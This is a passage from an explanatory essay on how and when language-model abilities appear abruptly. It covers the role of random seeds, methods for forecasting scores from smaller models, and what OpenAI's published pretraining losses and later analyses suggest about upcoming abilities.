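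The number of possible patterns may explain part of the difficulty. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight, and for parity a nearly correct choice is no better than a wrong one. There are few patterns that include almost all of the bits, and these were again easy to learn. Longer inputs also made learning harder. In a second task, each cell in a row depended on only three neighbouring cells in the previous row, but with rows of 512 cells the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the attention weights removed this obstacle too.

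Adding attention heads improved learning on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head is another chance to find the right pattern, which would explain why larger models acquire abilities earlier and more reliably. But adding layers made the parity task harder, so whether scale helps with a particular ability may depend on which part of the network grows.

### What changes from seed to seed

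The seed determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which produced 45 of the 50 Pythia runs, found that the seed usually makes little difference to test scores; only two runs were outliers. Similarly, *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds.

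But runs can agree on average and still differ in particular abilities. Van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between runs on individual answers, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that runs differ most in their predictions of rare words. On those words, runs of the same model ended training further apart than they had started.

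*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which small transformers were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 random seeds at each model size, and tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

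Size still set a limit. On a similar counting task, single-layer networks failed from every seed, however wide they were. On addition, successful runs appeared abruptly once a network had three layers, or two heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher who did only one run per size could therefore greatly overestimate the smallest size at which a network can learn the task.

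Fully training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset part of its final layers to random values 80 times, and trained each version further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the scores again formed two clusters, one near 0% and one at 25% or more. Random guessing scores 25%, so the clusters mainly separate models that gave valid answers from models that didn't, and are weak evidence of differences in knowledge. A model with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored about 25% or higher.

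### The odds and the single outcome

Suppose a model either has a skill and scores 90% on a test of it, or lacks the skill and scores 0%. Suppose also that the chance that a model acquires the skill rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over five model sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each size.

| Model size | Chance that a run acquires the skill | Average score over many runs | Chance that the developer first sees the skill here |
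|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 0.1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 27% | 27% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 45% | 32% |
| 4 | 0.7 | 63% | 22% |
| 5 (largest) | 0.9 | 81% | 9% |

The average score rises in a straight line, but the developer never sees this because each model scores either 0% or 90%. The skill is most likely to appear first at the third size, but a forecast naming that size would be wrong about two times out of three. In 41% of such series, at least one model would lack the skill even though a smaller model had it.

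Someone who trained 100 models at each size could estimate the chance that a model of that size learns the ability to within about ten percentage points. If the trend continued, they could also forecast the chance at the next size fairly well. The odds can be foreseeable even when the outcome of a single run is not, so anyone who calls such a jump unforeseeable has to say whether they mean the odds or the outcome for one particular model.

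The role of chance doesn't imply a gap in causation. Software produces the "random" starting values from the seed by a fixed calculation, and training is a calculation on those values and the data. Repeating a run with the same seed, data and arithmetic, in the same order, gives the same network with the same abilities. Parallel hardware may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently, but that has ordinary causes too. The result is random only relative to a description that leaves out the starting values, such as "a model with 70 million parameters trained on this text".

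Jumps that depend on the seed would therefore occur even if someone with the right theory could understand every effect, so they are weak evidence for limits on causal understanding. They do leave unexplained why one seed succeeds and another fails. The patching experiment identifies patterns that a successful run acquired, but it doesn't show why that run's starting values led to them when others did not.

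### From small models to large ones

These experiments used much smaller models than the ones whose jumps caused surprise. The largest model in the patching experiment had less than 1/400 as many parameters as GPT-3. The four abilities are also elementary, and Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Okawa and colleagues compare their image networks to the mice and fruit flies used in neuroscience, which are useful for forming hypotheses but don't justify direct conclusions about humans.

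Some evidence suggests that seeds matter less as models grow. Every run with at least 160 million parameters learned to copy. Fehlauer and colleagues, who studied the same five sizes of Pythia, found that the larger models' predictions grew more alike again across seeds late in training, while those of the smallest never did. But increasing size may only shift the uncertainty to harder abilities. If the chance of acquiring each ability rises over its own range of sizes, a model of any size could have some abilities that depend on the seed. Testing this on the largest models would require repeating training runs many times, and Liu and colleagues note that each run may cost millions of dollars.

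The experiments also cover only pre-training or similar further training. Even if abrupt learning of attention patterns explains how a model becomes able to copy a string, an ability that first appears during post-training may develop quite differently.

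## Predicting a large model's abilities from smaller ones

Before developers train a large model, they usually train several small ones and use the results to forecast how the large one will perform. Whether a jump counts as unforeseeable depends on how good such forecasts can be. In 2022, Wei and colleagues imagined a forecaster who simply extends the scores of smaller models. Forecasting methods have improved a good deal since then.

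### From loss to score

The standard procedure has a loss step and a score step. For the loss step, most researchers use a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain however large both became. A/N^α is the extra loss from too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on too little text. If α is 0.3, for example, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by about 19%. Researchers measure the losses of small models and choose the five constants (A, B, E, α and β) that best fit the measurements. They then put the planned model's N and D into the formula to get its expected loss.

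The score step turns a loss into a test score. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, measured the loss on the correct answers to a test, which they call the task loss, and found that the same formula fitted it well. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from the task loss, T, to the score. It can be written as

score = g + r / (1 + e^(k(T − T₀))),

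where g is the score from guessing, r is how far the score can rise above that, T₀ is the task loss at which half of the rise has happened, and k sets how steep the curve is.

They fitted both steps to 16 models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, then forecast the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion. Training the small models took less than 1% of the computation used for the two large ones. On four of the eight multiple-choice tests, both forecasts were within two percentage points of the actual scores, and the average error over all eight was about four points. Predicting the score directly from N and D, without first predicting the task loss, raised the average error to more than 30 points.

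Four points is a good result, since the 13-billion-parameter model took about 200 times as much computation as the largest of the small ones. But the researchers had picked favourable tests, leaving out two with noisy results. They also compared the probabilities of the written-out answers instead of asking the models to name a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. This format spared them from having to predict that jump.

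### How a small error grows

Suppose two researchers fit the score curve to the same small models, on a test with four options per question, so g is 25% and r is 75%. One gets k = 10 and T₀ = 0.9, and the other gets k = 8 and T₀ = 0.8.

| Task loss | Score on the curve with k = 10 | Score on the curve with k = 8 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 26.3% | 26.3% | 0.0 |
| 1.2 | 28.6% | 27.9% | 0.6 |
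| 1.1 | 33.9% | 31.2% | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 45.2% | 37.6% | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 79.8% | 62.5% | 17.3 |

On a test of 500 questions, chance typically moves a score near 28% by about two points. Scores from models with task losses of 1.2 or more therefore barely help in choosing between the two curves, yet the curves' forecasts for a model with a task loss of 0.8 differ by 17 points.

The score step can also magnify an error from the loss step. On the curve with k = 10, predicting a task loss of 0.84 instead of 0.80 lowers the forecast score from 80% to 73%. The same error at a task loss of 1.3 changes the forecast score by less than half a percentage point. This happened to Bhagia and colleagues on a set of difficult science questions, where their forecast of the 13-billion-parameter model's task loss was 9.4% too high and their forecast of its score was 17.5% too low.

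*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the loss formula's forecasts get worse as the gap in computation between the small and large runs widens.

### Why wrong answers matter

Even a perfect forecast of the task loss would not be enough to predict many multiple-choice scores. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 40%. If it spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, each gets 20% and the model answers correctly. If it puts all 60% on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The loss on the correct answer is the same in both cases.

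In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how much the scoring method affects predictability, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores and the computation used to train them. When the score was the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, about 90% of the questions in one benchmark had a correlation above 0.75. The share fell to 40% when they divided that probability by the total for all the listed options, and fell further when they marked answers as right or wrong.

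The Brier score, one of the gradual measures from the 2023 argument about metrics, did not restore the lost correlation, because it also depends on the probabilities given to the wrong options. Averaging over many questions doesn't reliably help either, since shifting probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the model's answer, depending on how close each option was to being chosen.

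Forecasting such a score requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together with scale. Presumably a model that learns what a plausible answer looks like gives more probability to all the plausible options. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. The researchers did not attempt the forecast, but they did find an ordinary explanation of why these scores are hard to predict.

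### How often the procedure works

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study to see how many followed a simple law, in which the score changes in proportion to an exponential function of the loss. Only 18 (39%) did. On the other 28, scores got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed.

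Only that last pattern is a capability jump, so the result doesn't mean that 61% of abilities arrive in jumps. A score that stays flat and then climbs may also follow an S-shaped curve, but the constants of that curve are hard to find from its flat part.

The same test can also behave differently in different experiments. Scores on a test of common-sense questions changed direction in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer options, among other changes. On another test, which of two training collections looked better depended on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues present all this as a finding about current practice. They point out that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned how.

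### What carries over when the data stay the same

Some of the unreliability seems to come from how developers run the small experiments. Before training, they have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with between 4 million and 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

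Small models were much more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Other researchers who concluded that scaling laws based on models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable may mostly have been looking at badly tuned models.

A forecast of a model's loss helps predict its abilities because models trained on the same data do about equally well at equal loss, as Du and colleagues found for models of different sizes. The same seems to hold for models with different settings or designs, and Lourie and colleagues confirmed it on a few easy tests for two transformer designs. The pattern fails when the training data differ. A model trained mostly on code and one trained mostly on novels could have the same loss on a third collection of text and still be good at different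 things.

With fixed data, then, a design that reaches every level of loss with less computation than another should also reach every ability with less computation, including abilities nobody has thought of testing. A developer can't tell from this what those abilities are or at what loss they appear. The prediction also requires a reliable comparison of losses at large scale, which small experiments can't always supply. The fitted laws held up over roughly a tenfold extrapolation, but further out, repeated fits varied widely, mainly in E, the loss that no amount of scale removes.

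### Getting a signal from models at chance level

When every available model scores at chance, the score step has almost nothing to work with. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got round this by training models further on examples of the task. These fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, so the rise appeared in weaker models. The more examples the researchers used, the earlier it came. They described the relationship with the formula

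L* = c + m × (ln d)^γ,

where L* is the loss at which the rise begins, d is the number of fine-tuning examples, and c, m and γ are fitted constants. Setting d to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt then gives the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, then checked its forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. They could predict the start of the rise when it required 4.3 times as much computation as the fitted models had used on a broad set of exam questions, 3.9 times as much on school math word problems, and about twice as much on two other tests.

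A tolerance of 0.1 is fairly generous at these distances. For another model family, Snell and colleagues forecast that models would begin to succeed on a hard programming test once the loss fell by a further 0.15, which they converted into growth from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. On that conversion, an error of 0.1 corresponds to more than a doubling in size, although many of their errors were smaller. Nobody can check the programming forecast, because that family has no model above 70 billion parameters. Snell and colleagues also acknowledge that OpenAI had forecast abilities across a thousandfold gap in computation, but for tasks on which the smaller models had already begun to succeed.

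A much longer forecast from near the floor comes from van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, who made the test easier and left the models as they were. They showed a model the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden. In a third version, a stronger "teacher" model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. The amount of help is the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test. They then fitted a single S-shaped curve to all the results, with the score depending on the sum

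β₁ × log₁₀ C + β₂ × H + β₃,

where C is the training computation and the three β's are fitted constants. Because computation and hints enter the same sum, a given amount of help substitutes for a given amount of scale. If β₁ were 2 and β₂ were 8, for example, a hint level of 0.5 would raise the score as much as a hundredfold increase in computation. Once the researchers know this exchange rate, they can set H to zero and calculate the score of a larger model on the original test.

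Their main test used Delphi, a series of openly available models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ operations. Without hints, scores on school math problems stayed near zero until about 10²² operations. When the models were given half the words in the solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%. The researchers then forecast the largest model's score using the teacher and only the models up to 10²⁰ operations. Their forecast was within three points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low.

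Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve predicted a score close to 100% for a model that got 12%, while the forecast with hints was off by three points.

These results warrant some caution. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several seeds at most model sizes, but 10.2 points with the original seeds alone. The main text's comparisons also exclude model families in which no model scored above zero, so they don't show how often the method would forecast an ability that never appears. Finally, the method requires problems with worked solutions, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable ones to become harder to find as models improve.

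### Learning from other people's models

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecasts instead of choosing a formula. It learned from 144 training runs of other models, with scores on 66 tasks throughout each run. It forecasts scores for the last 80% of a new run from the scores in the first 20% and the new model's probabilities for individual tokens. Its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for S-shaped curves, even though the researchers gave the curves the true future losses.

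The predictor also worked on 13 tasks held out of its training, and its stated uncertainty was about right, with 77.6% of results falling within ranges meant to contain 80%. But it predicts only about five times ahead in computation, within a single run, and only on classification tasks. A low average error could also hide an occasional missed jump. About 90% of the improvement over S-shaped curves came from using the history of scores, which is flat before a jump.

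Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, forecast the best scores developers can achieve with a given amount of pre-training computation, after post-training. They used results for thousands of models on six benchmarks to estimate a "capability boundary", a curve of score against computation that 98% of models should fall below. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next few months.

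On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. A flat boundary that ignored computation did only somewhat worse, missing its target by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The researchers also avoided extrapolating to larger amounts of computation, so they tested whether the boundary holds over time, not whether it predicts the abilities of larger models.

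Zhang and colleagues estimate that the score within reach of a 13-billion-parameter model on hard competition mathematics rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. They attribute the rise to progress in how developers train models. A forecast based on model size alone could not have predicted it, because the size was the same.

### The order in which skills arrive

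Knowing which abilities usually come before others may also help. Liu and colleagues tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks during training and recorded when each model first reached a fixed accuracy on each task. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that models learn skills in a stable order, generally learning combinations of skills after the individual skills.

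Across 45 pairs of models, the average agreement between the orders was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Copying came first, followed by simple operations such as putting a word in capitals, then changes of grammatical form, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge, and finally harder problems with several steps. The order was similar even for models trained on very different mixtures of text.

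However, it depends on how one defines success. When the researchers recorded when each model reached a certain fraction of its own best score, the agreement dropped substantially. Their explanation is that a weak model can reach that fraction early without being able to do the task. This is plausible, and a fixed accuracy is probably closer to what people mean by having an ability.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of combined tasks, such as translating a French word and then putting it in capitals, without using any of the model's scores on those tasks. They based each prediction on the learning curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks that produced internal activity in the model similar to that of the combined task. Depending on the model, the predictions accounted for about 68% to 84% of the variation in the true curves. When they based the predictions only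 on simple tasks, the average error rose by 13.5 percentage points, so the way a model learned the parts was a much poorer guide to how it learned the combination.

The method reconstructs when a model learned something it can already do, because the researchers measured internal activity only on prompts that the model answered correctly. It therefore doesn't quite forecast new abilities. The order in which abilities appear is more useful for prediction. If a model has just learned to translate single words, it will probably learn later to solve problems with several steps, but the order doesn't indicate how much later.

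### Which jumps can now be foreseen

Some jumps like those of the early 2020s are now foreseeable. Using hints, researchers can forecast a rise in school mathematics scores from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, although they have forecast that far ahead for only one family of models. By fine-tuning smaller models, they can predict when a rise will begin in models trained with two to four times as much computation. Once scores are clearly above chance, forecasts for models trained with a few hundred times as much computation are often accurate to within a few points. None of these methods can predict a jump that comes from a new way of training, like the one in competition mathematics.

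These results make the early surprises weaker evidence of limits on causal understanding. Given the same small models, one method had a median error of 21 points and another had 4.3, so much of the error came from the method. But better prediction doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. Like the Babylonian astronomers, someone could make good predictions with the formula for hints without knowing how the network solves any of the problems.

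Every method that forecasts a particular score also needs someone to name the task first. Calculating a task loss requires the correct answers, fine-tuning requires examples, hints require worked solutions, and a capability boundary requires the scores of many earlier models. The neural predictor can handle tasks it was not trained on, but somebody still has to write the questions and run them on the partly trained model. Researchers can forecast the overall loss without naming a task, but many different sets of abilities could produce the same loss.

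Developers can reduce this problem by testing for many abilities, but they can't write a test for one that hasn't occurred to them. Such an ability could surprise them even if its causes were fully understandable. In 2019, a researcher with all of these methods and an exact forecast of GPT-3's loss would still have had to think of testing whether a text predictor could add numbers.

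## What the training loss of the strongest models says about their next abilities

Most of the forecasts described so far concern fairly small open models, because the companies with the strongest models seldom publish their losses. An exception came on 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He did so mainly to propose that developers agree not to go below certain losses until they can monitor AI behaviour better, but the essay also links some losses to abilities. If such links hold, a developer who can forecast the next model's loss can also forecast something about what that model will do.

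### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested every model on the same code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the company has tracked this kind of score privately since at least 2019 and has used internal code for the test since GPT-3.5. The losses are for base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained.

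A loss of L means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens was e^(−L). Pachocki describes training as building a compressor, and the model could compress the text to L / ln 2 bits per token. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the losses below, and the other two columns are calculated from them.

| Model or stage | Loss | Typical probability of the right token | Bits per token |
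|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | 1.31 |
| First groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% | 1.10 |
| "Further transformative capabilities" expected | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

The typical probability of the right token rose by only about ten percentage points between GPT-3.5 and a model that could do original mathematics. A rise this small is less surprising if few tokens depend on the new skills, because learning them then hardly changes the average, as in the quantization model. Also, the test consists of code, so it measures mathematical skill only indirectly.

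As overfeed.news reports it, the forecast in the last row gives a rough range of loss for the next important change but doesn't specify any ability. That range is near one bit per token, where a model assigns the correct token a probability of about one half, but there is no obvious reason why that point should matter for any ability.

Pachocki seems aware of the gap. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, the essay itself lists four difficulties with using loss as a common measure. One is that loss is detached from evaluations that anyone could act on. Another is that nobody knows how low it can go. (The other two are that companies' figures are hard to compare and that loss leaves out progress made after pre-training.)

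### The bend in early 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It plots the models' losses against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

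The factor of seven is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article in the Swedish technology press, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. A wide range is unsurprising, because the fit has four constants (two slopes, a level and the date of the bend) and OpenAI published only 13 models. Only those released since February give much information about the steeper slope.

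The gentler slope is an average over two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better in the interim. The steady improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

Part of this shape could come from how the loss was measured. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new scheme needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token covers more text, and an equally good model's loss rises from 0.90 to about 0.95. That could have hidden real progress before 2026, but it wouldn't explain the later fall.

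The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a different worry, that recent models train with more focus on code and so may do better on this test without being better in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out text.

Even if the bend is real, it may have a mundane cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years' worth of research and spare computation within a few months. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw doesn't claim this explanation is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to be better.

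On that account, 0.156 a year is the speed of catching up and may not last. The choice of rate makes a great difference to any forecast of when a model will reach Pachocki's window:

| Assumed fall in loss per year | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 | Time from 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | 2.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 0.043 (rough average since GPT-4) | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
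| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 4.6 months | 6.2 months |

According to overfeed.news, Pachocki writes in the essay that a similar avalanche of advances in pre-training could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

A straight line through release dates is also a poor substitute for a scaling law. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training computation. That plot would help distinguish the candidate explanations. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, OpenAI just used more computation, and anyone who knew its plans could have predicted the bend. If they lay well below that curve, its methods must have improved.

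### When ability and loss come apart

Anthropic responded on 4 December with its own loss curve. In the accompanying article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the decline sped up in 2026, as OpenAI's did, though less clearly, perhaps partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies test on different text, so a loss threshold for OpenAI's models can't be applied to Anthropic's curve.

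Kaplan also stresses that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model produces answers and an algorithm reinforces whatever earned a high reward. OpenAI measures the loss before that stage, so nothing a model learns there can affect the figure. GPT-4o and o1 show how much this can matter. Both have a loss near 0.904, but The Rupture Brief reports that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. (o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps at length before answering.)

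GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are a more extreme pair. Their losses differ little despite nearly three years of progress between them, so someone tracking only loss would have seen little sign of that progress. Mowshowitz infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

In 2026 the mismatch reversed. Loss began to fall several times faster, but two indexes that combine many test results into one number, Epoch AI's and METR's, did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll's summary, three METR researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich, propose that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores even when loss barely changes. The balance between loss and this skill has varied over time across OpenAI's models. The proposal is a hypothesis in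 a lightly reviewed note, but something like it has to be true if both the losses and the indexes are accurate, because an index that depended on loss alone would have risen faster when loss began to fall faster.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capabilities began improving faster at about the time when developers began using more reinforcement learning, models began to reason in writing, and the computation spent on producing answers grew. All of this happened within a few months, so it is hard to say which change in training contributed most before 2026. One of the four measures showed no speed-up. It tests whether a model can submit working code within five attempts and without outside tools, a setting on which recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated. The same new training can evidently improve one ability much more than another.

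### How fast abilities improve at a fixed loss

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, put a number on the part that loss misses. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the loss of each base model, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted the formula

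index = a + b × loss + c × release date,

where the index is Epoch AI's and a, b and c are constants. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in the models' scores.

The constant c measures how fast scores rise among models with the same loss. Ivanov estimates it at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast as progress overall, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

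Ivanov calculated the losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice of dataset made little difference to the result. Given Ord's worry about code, this is reassuring about loss on code as a general measure, though it can't show that OpenAI's particular test is sound.

The release date in the formula stands for everything that changed over those 18 months, so the 6.9 points may not all come from post-training. The sample is also small, at nineteen models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the strongest closed models. The history of OpenAI's models suggests that the share isn't constant. It must have been close to 100% from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and was presumably much lower once loss began to fall quickly.

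### Reading a threshold off the curve

The statement "Groundbreaking mathematics arrives at a loss of 0.76" describes one event, which is not enough to establish a law. Any other quantity that changed steadily over the period, such as OpenAI's electricity bill, also had some value on the day the first such result appeared, and could equally be used to state a threshold. To treat the loss as special, we would need evidence that models reach the ability at that loss and not before, even when they differ in other ways.

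Some small studies do have evidence of this kind. In experiments by Du and colleagues, for example, models of different sizes trained on the same data crossed the threshold at the same loss. OpenAI's series has only a few models at each level of loss, and the company changed its training methods along the way.

The series also shows only roughly where the threshold is. If the last model without the ability had a loss of 0.80 and the first model with it had 0.76, the threshold could be anywhere between those values. Its apparent position also depends on how hard people tried, since a somewhat weaker model might have solved an open problem if OpenAI had given it more computation to think with or more problems to attempt.

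Even if the loss at which an ability appears were measured well, it would rise as training methods improved. Ivanov's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast. Of the 13.3 points gained on the index in a year, 6.9 came at a fixed loss and the other 6.4 came from the fall in loss. If an ability appears whenever the index reaches a certain level, models a year later will reach that level at a higher loss, and the difference will be about 1.1 times (6.9/6.4) the usual yearly fall in loss.

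In principle, a model's loss can be completely unrelated to its abilities. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model could still be extremely capable. No developer would build such a model except to cheat on the measure, so the example doesn't undermine comparisons between ordinary models. But it shows that a given loss is neither necessary for an ability nor part of having it.

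In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in response to the chart that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". This seems right as far as the public record goes. But people outside OpenAI could hardly have made such a prediction, since the company had not published the scale they would have needed. OpenAI's own researchers had the figures, and what they privately expected is unknown. The lack of public predictions therefore doesn't show that someone with the private data could not have foreseen where these abilities would fall.

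Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 has one advantage over a threshold identified afterwards, which is that it is on record before any result at that loss has been announced. It is still hard to test, because almost any striking result from a model in that range would count as transformative, yet a sceptic could dismiss almost any result as not transformative enough. A testable version would specify a set of tasks, a score on each, the amount of post-training, and which results would count against it.

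### Surprises about timing and surprises about kind

Many recent surprises about AI are about timing. Somebody had described the ability years earlier but was wrong about the date. A person can make this kind of mistake and still understand the subject. Someone who expected a bridge to open in 2030 and sees it open in 2027 has misjudged the builders' speed, but may understand bridges well. A surprise about kind, by contrast, involves an ability that nobody had thought of.

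The sharpest revisions of November 2026 concerned timing. That month, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Larsen and colleagues belong, reported in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all the update's authors now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author who expected this same ability soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

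Their main evidence was METR's estimate, published in early November, that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), progress there has become roughly twice as fast, and METR guesses that AI is the main reason. Growth in training computation did not speed up. At the new pace, an ability that was three years away would be eighteen months away. Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, had not expected so large an effect, but this surprise too is about speed.

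The estimate is open to dispute. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have proposed some of their own:

- nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024 and was still running when METR's report appeared, observes that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. People had attributed OpenAI's speed-up to that method, and not to AI doing research.
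- dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data quite well.

If the explanation is a method that arrived late, the company's progress accelerates once, whereas AI that speeds up AI research could keep accelerating it. Timing then becomes harder to forecast, because the speed of progress depends on the models' abilities, which are what forecasters are trying to predict. Davidson takes the report as some evidence that the acceleration will continue, but thinks it still might not.

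The mathematical ability at a loss of 0.76 probably also surprised most people mainly by when it appeared, since the idea of machines that prove theorems is much older than language models. GPT-3's ability to add was closer to a surprise about what kind of ability would appear, because it was not obvious even to test for it.

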